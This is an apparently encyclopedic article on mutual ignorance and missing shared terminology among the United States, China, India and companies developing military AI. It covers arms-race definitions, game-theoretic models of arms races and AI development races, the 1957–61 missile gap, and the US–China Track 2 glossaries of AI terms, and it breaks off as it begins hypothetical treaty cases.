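# Lack of shared vocabulary and mutual knowledge between states and companies developing military AI

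## The claim that rivals in military AI do not understand each other

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces, for tasks ranging from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon is, broadly, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action, though governments dispute the exact definition. The United States, China and India all develop military AI, and each keeps much of the work secret. Some strategists think this secrecy and the lack of agreed terms for discussing the technology make an arms race more likely.

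*The Age of AI* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, brought the worry that rivals in military AI do not understand each other to a wide audience. Kissinger had conducted nuclear diplomacy with the Soviet Union as US secretary of state, Schmidt had run Google, and Huttenlocher was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked how leaders could know, short of an actual conflict, "whether they are ahead or behind in an arms race" when a rival trains its AI in secret. They wrote that talks might help, but that the parties would start with little agreement on the nature of the problem "or even the vocabulary necessary for discussing it". They expected both mutual restraint and a common definition of restraint to be harder to achieve than ever before. They wanted major countries to begin discussing strategy, doctrine and morality before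 a crisis forced them to.

The version of the claim that names India alongside the United States and China comes from Gizmodo's *Countries and Companies Have No Idea What Each Other Are Working On*, a journalist's summary. The summary extends the complaint to technology companies and describes countries as talking past each other on military uses. It also quotes the authors' proposal that negotiators should try to moderate an arms race and make sure that both sides "know, in general terms, what the other is doing". *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Gardels's essay on the book, gives more of their proposals. Rival leaders would speak regularly and look for points where their doctrines correspond. Nuclear states would check their fail-safe systems against cyberattack, and adversaries would agree on ways to give people more time to decide in a crisis.

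Gardels also argues that ignorance leads governments to arm, because a government that cannot tell what its rival has built will take any advantage it can get, which leaves the rival less certain than before. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about how leaders behave, and ignorance could just as well make a government cautious or complacent. *The Metamorphosis*, a 2019 essay in The Atlantic that the same three writers published two years before the book, asked whether weapons of unknowable power would make conflict more or less likely, but did not answer.

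### Missing words and missing knowledge

The claim combines two easily confused complaints. One is that the parties lack a shared vocabulary and so interpret the same word differently, and the other is that one party does not know the other's capabilities, plans or intentions.

Rivals can end up in a dispute over what a word means even when neither is hiding anything. In a hypothetical case, a northern and a southern navy agree to keep "autonomous" drones away from a disputed reef. The northern navy means drones that choose their own targets, and the southern navy means any drone that steers itself. When the northern navy sends self-steering survey drones to the reef in good faith, the southern navy sees a breach.

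Now suppose the two navies agree on every definition, and the northern navy builds a large computing centre to schedule ship repairs. Southern analysts can see the building from a satellite but cannot see the software inside it. The shared definitions don't help them find out whether the software picks targets, so they have to allow for the chance that it does.

The distinction between lacking a shared vocabulary and lacking mutual knowledge affects what a remedy would have to do. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) lists conditions that make arms control feasible, including clarity about the restraint that countries want and the capacity to verify that others comply. Differing vocabularies hinder clarity and missing knowledge hinders verification, so a treaty limiting military AI would have to address both. A more modest arrangement, such as one for warning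 that a drone has strayed, might need only a few agreed words.

The major powers have some common language for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a critical review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the G20 countries, including Russia and China, backed common guidelines on AI in 2019. The United States and India are also G20 members. But those guidelines concern AI in general, and governments that agree AI should be "trustworthy" can still disagree about what an officer means by "autonomous".

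Knowledge also comes in degrees. Two sides have mutual knowledge when each knows the fact in question, here what the other is building and why. They have common knowledge when each also knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The difference can matter in a crisis. Suppose the southern navy has learned that northern drones cannot fire without a human order, but the northern navy does not know that it has learned this. Northern commanders may still fear that the southern navy will strike first out of a mistaken fear of the drones, and may prepare to strike before it does. The book calls for each side to know in general terms what the other is doing, which is mutual knowledge. Regular talks could do more, because both parties would know that both had heard what was said.

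### The actors, and why their work is hard to count

The central actor in the United States is the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. It buys from established arms makers, newer defence firms such as Palantir and Anduril, and general AI developers such as OpenAI and Google. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), draw on state-owned arms groups, universities and private technology companies. India's Ministry of Defence has a research arm, the Defence Research and Development Organisation, and works with start-ups and state-owned manufacturers such as Bharat Electronics.

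Companies are more prominent in AI than they were in the development of nuclear weapons, which governments led. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, observed that scientists at a handful of American companies were far ahead of any comparable government effort. A government that wants to tell a rival what its country can do with AI may therefore have to ask its own companies first.

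Kissinger drew another contrast with the nuclear case in a public conversation with Schmidt at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* in December 2021. He said nuclear technology "was large and could be counted". The superpowers could count each other's warheads and launchers and check the count by surveillance. According to Kissinger and Allison, constraints emerged where such checks were feasible.

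Military AI is hard to count in this way. It is software, so an armed force can copy it onto a thousand machines without building anything that a satellite could photograph. It has civilian uses, and a program that recognises vehicles for a traffic authority needs only modest changes to recognise them for an artillery unit. It also sits inside other systems, so a drone looks the same on the runway before and after an update that lets it choose targets.

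Kissinger and colleagues describe the same difficulty in more general terms. They write that three qualities have traditionally helped to keep military technology apart from civilian technology: differentiation (a technology has only military or only civilian applications), concentrated control (a government can easily manage it), and the magnitude of its destructive effect. AI has great destructive potential, but it serves both military and civilian purposes and spreads easily. Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* quotes their further point that, because such systems learn and change, even the power that owns an AI weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is". Some uncertainty would therefore remain even if a rival disclosed everything it knew.

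Outsiders can still see some of the machinery behind AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. Chip factories and data centres are large enough for outsiders to count. They can learn from this how much computing a country can do, but very little about what its armed forces do with it.

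### Why a government might prefer not to be understood

Even if mutual ignorance is dangerous, a state can have reasons to keep its rivals ignorant. *The Metamorphosis* notes that an adversary's ignorance of a state's AI is a strategic advantage, which the state would give up in any negotiation that required disclosure. Kissinger returned to the point in the 2021 conversation, saying that a government warning an adversary against some use of AI may teach the adversary about something it had not yet developed. Two governments could therefore both accept that secrecy raises the risk of an arms race and still stay silent, because disclosure would put each at a disadvantage while its rival got part of the benefit.

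Diplomats can use confidence-building measures to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. These are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that make a state's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. Governments can negotiate them in official talks, known as Track 1. Experts who do not represent their governments can explore them beforehand in Track 2 dialogues, where a bad idea does less harm. Kissinger and Allison proposed an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists on the Track 2 model.

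In 2021, Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that there were no diplomatic discussions on the subject. He wanted them to begin before a tragedy, whereas talks on nuclear weapons had begun after one. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) reported that academic experts were already holding unofficial "Track 2" dialogues. Schmidt's description is now out of date, since the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents.

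### Whether "arms race" is the right term

The book described an arms race as something negotiators should moderate. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, denied that same year that there was one.

The disagreement is partly about the definition. The sense of "arms race" that matters most for the book's argument is a build-up in which rivals each add weapons or capabilities faster than they otherwise would because the other is doing the same. Scharre used a stricter test, from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Wallace required abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations at the same time, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic factors. The rivals also had to be roughly comparable in capability, with closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5%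 a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, which could reach 20 or 25%.

Scharre wrote that the United States and China arguably met the rivalry conditions for an arms race, but that military AI did not meet the spending condition. He cited an estimate of $5 billion for the Department of Defense's AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. He also objected that AI is not a weapon and is closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, similarly argued that counting battleships or missiles showed who led earlier races, whereas competition in AI is largely between businesses and is better measured by market share than by stockpiles.

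Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", which describes a situation in which steps that one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which then arms in turn. This can happen at any level of spending. In his main example, one state automates its forces to react faster than humans can, and its rivals may feel bound to do the same even if the machines decide badly, leaving them all with less human control over war. He also feared that states would cut corners on testing to field systems first. Militaries have cut testing under milder pressure. The programme for the V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre therefore advised officials to avoid the phrase "arms race", since rivals who believe they are in one have a reason to hurry.

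Scharre does not treat all arms competition as a mistake. He cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argued that arming can be rational even when the other side is sure to respond. This is a problem for the view that ignorance drives arms races, because two governments that understood each other perfectly might still arm.

The spending figures have changed a great deal since 2021. In April 2026 the Department of Defense requested $54.6 billion for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The department's total request for fiscal year 2027 was $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the current budget. Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that the plans for drones and counter-drone weapons were the department's largest investment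 in these technologies so far. According to Defense One (2026), the group absorbed Replicator, a programme the department announced in 2023 to counter China by fielding large numbers of cheap drones.

The request for this one office is an imprecise measure of AI spending. An official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the money was for "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and sustainment. It would therefore pay for airframes and spare parts as well as AI, while AI for logistics or intelligence may be elsewhere in the budget. Taken at face value, a 42% rise is far beyond Wallace's threshold. The request is also about 3.6% of the total, five times the share that Scharre cited for all AI research, but those two percentages do not measure the same thing.

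The $54.6 billion was also only a request, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that just $1 billion of it was in the base budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget measures outside the annual spending bills. Novelly (2026), in *'A terrible risk'*, reported that by June senators doubted another such bill would pass. Even $1 billion would be more than four times what the office had received the year before.

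The Senate's version was still a draft on 19 November, when *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) described the Senate Appropriations Committee's objections to relying on reconciliation. The committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, shows nearly $69 billion moved from one-time money into regular funding, with drones among the priorities. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion, which it calls the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in US history in real terms. It notes that this is 3.22% of national output, well below the Cold War average.

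Scharre's argument that the sums are too small is therefore much weaker for the United States, though a single year's request does not establish the sustained growth that Wallace had in mind. The cause of the growth is less clear, because the committee names China first among the adversaries it wants to deter but also cites Russia, Iran and North Korea, low stocks of munitions, and years in which budget requests lagged behind inflation. Wallace's test applies to both rivals at once, so it also requires comparable figures for China.

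## How not knowing a rival's motives can cause an arms race

Spending figures can show that two rivals are arming unusually fast, but they reveal little about why. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) uses a mathematical game between two states to explain how not knowing a rival's motives could lead governments to arm when they would rather not. Both states reason correctly, and both very probably prefer peace. Under certain conditions they are still certain to arm, because neither can rule out that the other is aggressive.

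The strategist Thomas Schelling illustrated the underlying idea in 1960 with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other will, or that the other fears being shot. The political scientist Robert Jervis later used a similar game to describe the security dilemma. He thought the resulting arms spiral depended partly on irrational leaders, because two rational leaders who knew that both preferred peace should be able to refrain from arming. Baliga and Sjöström instead assumed that leaders are rational but do not know whether the other prefers peace.

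### How fear of a few aggressive states spreads to the rest

In the game, two states decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. What each state gains or loses depends on both choices:

| | Rival arms | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **State arms** | −c | m − c |
| **State refrains** | −d | 0 |

Here c is a state's cost of building the weapon, m (the paper's μ) is the gain from being the only state with it, and d is the loss from being the only state without it. Each state knows its own c but not its rival's. Both know everything else, including how likely each possible value of c is.

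The cost of arming, c, includes money, whatever else the leader would have done with the resources, and any moral reluctance. Private benefits such as prestige or a grateful constituency reduce it. The lower a government's c, the more eager it is to arm, so a state that does not know its rival's c does not know its rival's motives.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that d is larger than any possible c, so every state would rather arm than face an armed rival without the weapon. Aggressive states, whose c is below m, arm whatever their rivals do. All other states like mutual restraint best, but have to guess what the rival will do. If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability p, arming is worth (1 − p)m − c on average and refraining is worth −pd, so arming is better when p is above (c − m)/(d − m). A state whose c is just above m will therefore arm on a slight suspicion, and the suspicion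 needed grows with c.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that m is 1, d is 10, and the rival's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 8. About 6.7% of possible rivals have a cost below 1 and always arm. That risk is small, but the possible loss of 10 is large enough that every state with a cost below 1.6 also arms to avoid it. The chance of facing an armed rival is then 14.7%, which leads states with somewhat higher costs to arm as well.

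| Chance that the rival arms | States that then prefer to arm |
|---|---|
| 6.7% | those with a cost below 1.60 |
| 14.7% | below 2.32 |
| 24.3% | below 3.18 |
| 35.8% | below 4.22 |
| 49.6% | below 5.46 |
| 66.2% | below 6.96 |
| 86.1% | all of them |

States do all this reasoning before any of them builds anything. Only one possible rival in fifteen is aggressive, and a state with a cost of 5 arms only if it puts the chance of facing an armed rival above 44%. It still arms, because it can work out what states slightly more eager to arm will do and how others will respond to them.

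Two states that each have a cost of 5 and cannot see each other's costs will therefore both arm, and each will lose 5. If they know each other's costs, both can refrain and lose nothing. They may still arm, because each would do so if it expected the other to. But mutual restraint is then a choice that both can sensibly stick to, which it is not in this example when the costs are hidden.

An arms race can be avoided if just one state's motives are common knowledge. Suppose everyone knows that a northern state has a cost of 5, while its southern rival's cost remains secret. The northern state then fears only the 6.7% chance that its rival is aggressive, which is too small to make it arm. The southern state can work this out, so it can also refrain from arming unless it is aggressive. In principle, a government could therefore prevent a race by making its own motives plain, without waiting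 for its rival to do the same.

The fear does not always spread to everyone. Baliga and Sjöström show that it does if, for every possible cost c, the share of states with a cost no higher than c is at least c/d. This condition requires enough states at each level of eagerness to pass the fear on to the next. (Costs in the paper start at zero, so a few states are aggressive however small m is. In the illustration they start at 0.5, and the chain begins only because m is larger than that.) Now suppose that 2% of possible rivals are aggressive and the other 98% have costs between 5 and 8. Fear of the 2% would lead only states with a cost below 1.18 to arm. Only the aggressive states have costs that low, so the fear spreads no further and the rest can refrain.

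In this model, broad uncertainty about what a rival wants causes the arms race. A government can escape the race without knowing its rival's exact motives, as long as it has good reason to believe the rival is reluctant to arm. This gives some support to the modest request in *The Age of AI* that each side know in general terms what the other is doing, provided that what it learns is relevant to the other's motives.

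Baliga and Sjöström assume that mutual distrust causes races, and they write that their paper cannot settle the Cold War argument with deterrence theorists, who thought that wars came from too little toughness. Their result also requires m, the value of being the only state with a weapon, to be small. If that value is greater than the weapon's cost, both states will arm however well they understand each other. Military AI might be such a weapon, in which case better understanding would not prevent a race.

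The assumption that arming is always the best reply to arming can also fail. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) studied a different game, in which two sides bargain and may fight. They found that toughness encourages toughness only when fighting would do both sides little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects a tough opponent has more reason to back down, so fear does not escalate.

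### When talk is enough to prevent the race

Governments that try to prevent such a race by stating their motives have trouble being believed, because every state wants its rival to stay unarmed, even a state that plans to arm. They all have a reason to claim to be peaceful, and a claim that everyone makes carries no information. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found a way for messages to work even when they require no sacrifice and cannot be enforced.

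In the model, states fall into three groups by their cost of arming. Very tough states have the lowest costs and include all the aggressive states, fairly tough states come next, and normal states have the highest costs. Before deciding whether to arm, each state announces either "Dove" or "Hawk". Normal and very tough states say Dove, and fairly tough states say Hawk. If both say Hawk, neither arms, because each has learned that the other is not aggressive. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, very tough states arm and normal states do not.

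A fairly tough state says Hawk because it cares most about matching its rival, arming if the rival arms and refraining if it refrains. Saying Hawk provokes more rivals into arming, but afterwards the state knows exactly what its rival will do. A normal state says Dove because it would rather accept a small risk of betrayal than provoke so many arms races. A very tough state also says Dove, because it hopes to arm against a rival that trusts it.

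This sorting breaks the chain because the fairly tough states were the ones that passed fear on from aggressive states to normal ones. Once they have identified themselves, a normal state that hears Dove is facing either a normal rival or a very tough one. If very tough states are rare enough, trusting the rival is worth the risk. Baliga and Sjöström prove that as m shrinks towards zero and aggressive states become rarer, the probability of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

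Mutual restraint becomes more likely only slowly as aggressive states become rarer. Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, d is still 10, and m is 0.1, so that one state in 80 is aggressive. With these values, the paper's equations give mutual restraint about 62% of the time. In another 23% of cases, a very tough state arms against a normal one that trusted it. With one aggressive state in 800, mutual restraint rises to about 85%. In the earlier illustration, where one state in fifteen is aggressive, the equations have no solution, so this arrangement cannot exist. This kind of talk therefore works only if truly aggressive governments are very rare and governments know that they are.

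Even then, success is only one possible outcome. There is always an equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says. In another, the messages carry information, but mutual restraint occurs only about half the time.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) presents a less hopeful model, in which every sender gains from the receiver's cooperation and free messages convey nothing, whether one side speaks or both do. Messages become partly informative if sending them requires a small sacrifice that is greater for one kind of sender than for another. This model differs from Baliga and Sjöström's on whether some states care enough about matching their rival to identify themselves as hawks. Diplomats can't easily check that in advance, so it is safer if a statement of peaceful intent requires a sacrifice that an aggressive government would be less willing to make.

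Talks between rivals have a mixed record in the historical cases that Baliga and Sjöström offer. Britain tried to avert a battleship race with Germany in 1912 and proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish line and the race went ahead. In 1935 Germany accepted a limit on its fleet of 35% of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to keep to it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning some nuclear tests in 1963, and both may have been sincere. Baliga and Sjöström also count India and Pakistan as a current case of distrust driving escalation. The British had no way to tell in 1935 whether Germany was sincere. The model offers no solution to this problem, because an aggressive state can exploit any agreement that normal states are willing to trust.

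### Models in which more knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the danger tends to grow the more the teams know about their own and each other's abilities.

Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

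In the model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 face no risk of disaster if neither knows either team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

A close race is more dangerous when both teams can see that it is close. With full information and an enmity of 1, the leading team's safety level equals the size of its lead, up to a limit of 1. A team ahead by 1 can be completely safe. A team ahead by 0.1 cuts its safety level to 0.1 because any more caution would risk letting its rival overtake it, and this leaves a 90% chance of disaster. When teams do not know their rivals' capabilities, only weak teams have much reason to take risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak.

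With less enmity, the order can change. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 78% when each team knows only its own capability, and 67% when each knows both teams' capabilities. In that case, teams that know their own capability would be safer if they also knew each other's.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) traced much of the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model to its assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In their own model, the weaker side sometimes wins by luck, and a "decisiveness" parameter sets how reliably a small lead brings victory. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one that leads by 0.5 wins about 95%.

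In the later paper's main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, 6 is also the point above which the race is more dangerous when states know each other's capabilities. Below it, the race is more dangerous when each state knows only its own. When luck decides much of the result, cutting corners gains a state little, so even close rivals stay careful, and a state that can see it is hopelessly behind has no reason to gamble. *Racing to the Precipice* and the later paper both find that states are safest when none of them knows any state's capability, but no government can choose to be ignorant of its own.

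According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, races are less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. Governments that expect fast and predictable progress are also likely to think that small leads matter. If so, disclosing a country's military AI capabilities could help while the technology is uncertain and do harm once the route to the next advance is clear.

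Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, everyone could see how far it had got. The United States was close behind, hurried its own programme and had a satellite in orbit within four months. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals, unaware of its progress, did not race. Most states that sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. In the race for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind and built quickly. Four cases chosen to fit a model cannot test it, and the space race was fairly safe, as Emery-Xu and colleagues admit. But the Sputnik case shows that reliable news of a rival's success can speed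 up a competition.

These models contradict Baliga and Sjöström less than they seem to, because the uncertainty is about a different fact. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, a state does not know whether its rival wants to arm, and learning that it doesn't removes the reason for arming. In the technology races, each side knows that the other wants to win and is unsure only about who is ahead. Learning that the race is close gives both a reason to hurry. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, finds that a laggard which is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up with the leader before using a risky technology. The same information about who is ahead can therefore have different effects, depending on how hostile the two sides are.

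The models also measure different harms. Baliga and Sjöström count how often states build weapons, while Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and later Emery-Xu's group, calculate the chance of an accident that harms everyone. A disclosure could make an accident more likely even if neither state builds more weapons. The prizes differ too, since one side wins a technology race and the other loses, while both states in the arms race game can stop and be content.

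What governments disclose about their military AI therefore matters. A rival can learn how advanced a drone swarm is from a demonstration flight. It learns more about how the swarm's owner intends to behave from a rule that forbids the swarm to fire without a human order, if it believes the rule. Together, these models suggest that disclosing intentions is more likely to calm a race, while disclosing capabilities is more likely to speed one up. Governments can't always separate the two, since a rival that wants proof of the rule may have to inspect the swarm.

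### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

We can check these ideas against the missile race, because there are records of what American officials believed about Soviet missiles, what missiles the Soviet Union had, and what the United States built before and after it found out.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an ICBM, and it launched two Sputniks that autumn. American intelligence could follow the missile tests but not see whether the Soviet Union was putting missiles into service. That December, analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs.

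The "gap" was the lead that Americans expected the Soviet Union to gain. Later estimates were lower than the first, but still far too high. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written inside the CIA, compared the forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Air Force forecast | Main US forecast |
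|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Analysts had hardly any evidence of Soviet missiles in service, but they reasoned that this proved little because spy planes had not covered much of the Soviet Union. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimates, wrote in a February 1961 draft briefing note reproduced in the CIA file that the evidence was so fragmentary that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers because the Soviet ICBM was too important a threat to leave out.

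With so few facts, the forecasts depended heavily on what each agency thought the Soviet Union wanted. Parkinson and Potter report that the agencies disagreed about whether its aim was military superiority, a strong deterrent, or a modest force alongside a space programme. The Air Force believed the aim was superiority, and by August 1960 it had the highest forecast for mid-1963, at 700 launchers. The Army and Navy had the lowest, at 200. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and their estimates of the ICBM force were more accurate. In this case, not knowing a rival's motives led to errors about its capabilities, so it was hard to separate the two kinds of ignorance as the models do.

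Officials who relied on a judgment about motives also found it hard to persuade others. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senators led by Lyndon Johnson summoned Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, and demanded to know why the method had changed. Dulles replied that the new estimate also used better evidence.

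Evidence from several sources disproved the missile gap. In August 1960 a Corona satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them that the gap was a hoax. Photographs taken that June and July identified two ICBM complexes. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the intelligence estimate of that September, made "a sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. It attributed the low number to a Soviet decision in about 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. The Air Force dissented and put the figure at about 50. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite flight in late 1961.

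The United States had been building ICBMs all the while, and Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. They think credible disclosure by the Soviet Union might have prevented the race. But disclosure would have revealed how weak the Soviet ICBM force was, and Khrushchev was exaggerating its strength to win concessions. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, a weak state with no wish to race would have said Dove, but Khrushchev said something closer to Hawk, and American officials had no easy way to find out that he was bluffing.

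Soon after taking office in January 1961, President John F. Kennedy tripled the rate at which the United States built Polaris missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. Forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were still high, and officials could not rule out a large Soviet force, so ignorance is a reasonable explanation of his decision. It is a less convincing explanation of the buildup that followed. In September 1961 the government learned that it was well ahead, yet by 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000 ICBMs, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. A later American estimate, published by the State Department, put the number of operational Soviet launchers in October 1963 at only 105 to 120.

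One could answer that Kennedy's government knew what its rival had but not what it wanted, which is the condition under which Baliga and Sjöström predict a race. Satellites had shown how many launchers the Soviet Union had, but not what it planned. Penkovsky had warned that it would eventually have many missiles, and the September 1961 estimate still held that its leaders wanted several hundred launchers. But the same estimate also limits how much of the American buildup fear can explain. It put the Soviet force at no more than 125 launchers in mid-1963 and projected that the Soviet Union might then add up to 150 a year, for at most 425 by mid-1965, less than half of what the United States built.

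Domestic politics may account for much of the difference. *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), a study of Kennedy's missile programme, disputes the official justification for the build-up and points instead to programmes inherited from President Eisenhower, bargaining between government departments, and the political climate created by the missile gap. Parkinson and Potter also write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual armed services. The historian Zelizer describes the gap as one of the charges Democrats used against Republicans on national security. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that Kennedy chose to believe the Air Force's numbers, which were consistently the highest.

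Secrecy helped these interests. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* explains that Eisenhower's government could not refute the charge of a missile gap in the 1960 election campaign without revealing how it spied on the Soviet Union. The August 1960 estimate still forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles, so the account overstates what officials knew when it says that photographs from U-2 spy planes had already disproved the gap. But voters and members of Congress knew less than the administration did, and had to judge the danger from leaks and speeches.

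A state may therefore begin a build-up out of ignorance and continue it after learning the truth. The United States similarly started its atomic bomb project in the Second World War because it feared that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, noted that those running the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

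## The parallel American and Chinese glossaries of AI terms

American and Chinese experts began discussing military AI in October 2019, in a Track 2 dialogue run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). They soon found that they could not assume that they meant the same thing by the same words, whereas American and Soviet officials in the missile race of the 1950s had agreed on what an intercontinental ballistic missile was. In August 2024 the American and Chinese teams each published a glossary, covering largely the same terms.

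### Why there are two glossaries

At a forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019, Brookings asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the United States and China could hold talks on AI and national security. The first round followed in October. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described the forum in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion among participants. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the talks for Brookings, said that people in both capitals were then speaking of an AI arms race, alarmed by AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. Meserole feared that the two countries would build up their AI without a channel of communication and stumble into a conflict that neither wanted.

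Some members of the dialogue have been close to their governments. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, leads the American team. The Chinese working group on terms includes two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

According to Kahl, participants noticed early on that without shared definitions they could not understand each other's views precisely. They set up a working group on terminology, which seems to have first aimed to produce a single text. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), an interim report from that April, describes a plan for one comprehensive manual. The Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and 25 of these had reached "joint interpretation".

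The American and Chinese teams discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024 and compared the definitions that their own governments' agencies had published. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they did not want the "lowest common denominator" of a shared definition. They went through 23 terms in Bali that June, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and published the glossaries on 30 August.

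A merged definition has to leave out whatever the two sides disagree about. Both could accept that an autonomous weapon is "a weapon able to act with some independence" without knowing whether the other counts a particular missile. Placing two definitions side by side shows the disagreement. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control" it was mapping how each country's technology, security culture and sense of risk shaped its understanding. At the same event, Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to pay for the dialogue, called the result a "common glossary", although it keeps the two countries' definitions separate.

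The experts convened by Brookings (2024) took the American glossary's definitions from government publications where they could, many of them from the Department of Defense, and stressed that none of the definitions was official. The Chinese glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 entries under the same five headings. It draws on a 2011 PLA dictionary of military terms, a military encyclopaedia, national technical standards and government papers, and some entries were written for the glossary. The entry on intelligent weapons was compiled from 20 years of Chinese scholars' views.

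Less official text may have been available for the Chinese glossary. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed the dialogue's war games, said the United States had published and publicly discussed policies on military AI, while participants were still waiting for comparable statements from China. The Chinese glossary therefore reflects partly what the government has said and partly what informed scholars think.

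### What the definitions would permit and forbid

Seemingly small differences between the glossaries matter when a promise depends on them. In each hypothetical case below, the United States and China make the same promise, but each interprets it using its own glossary.
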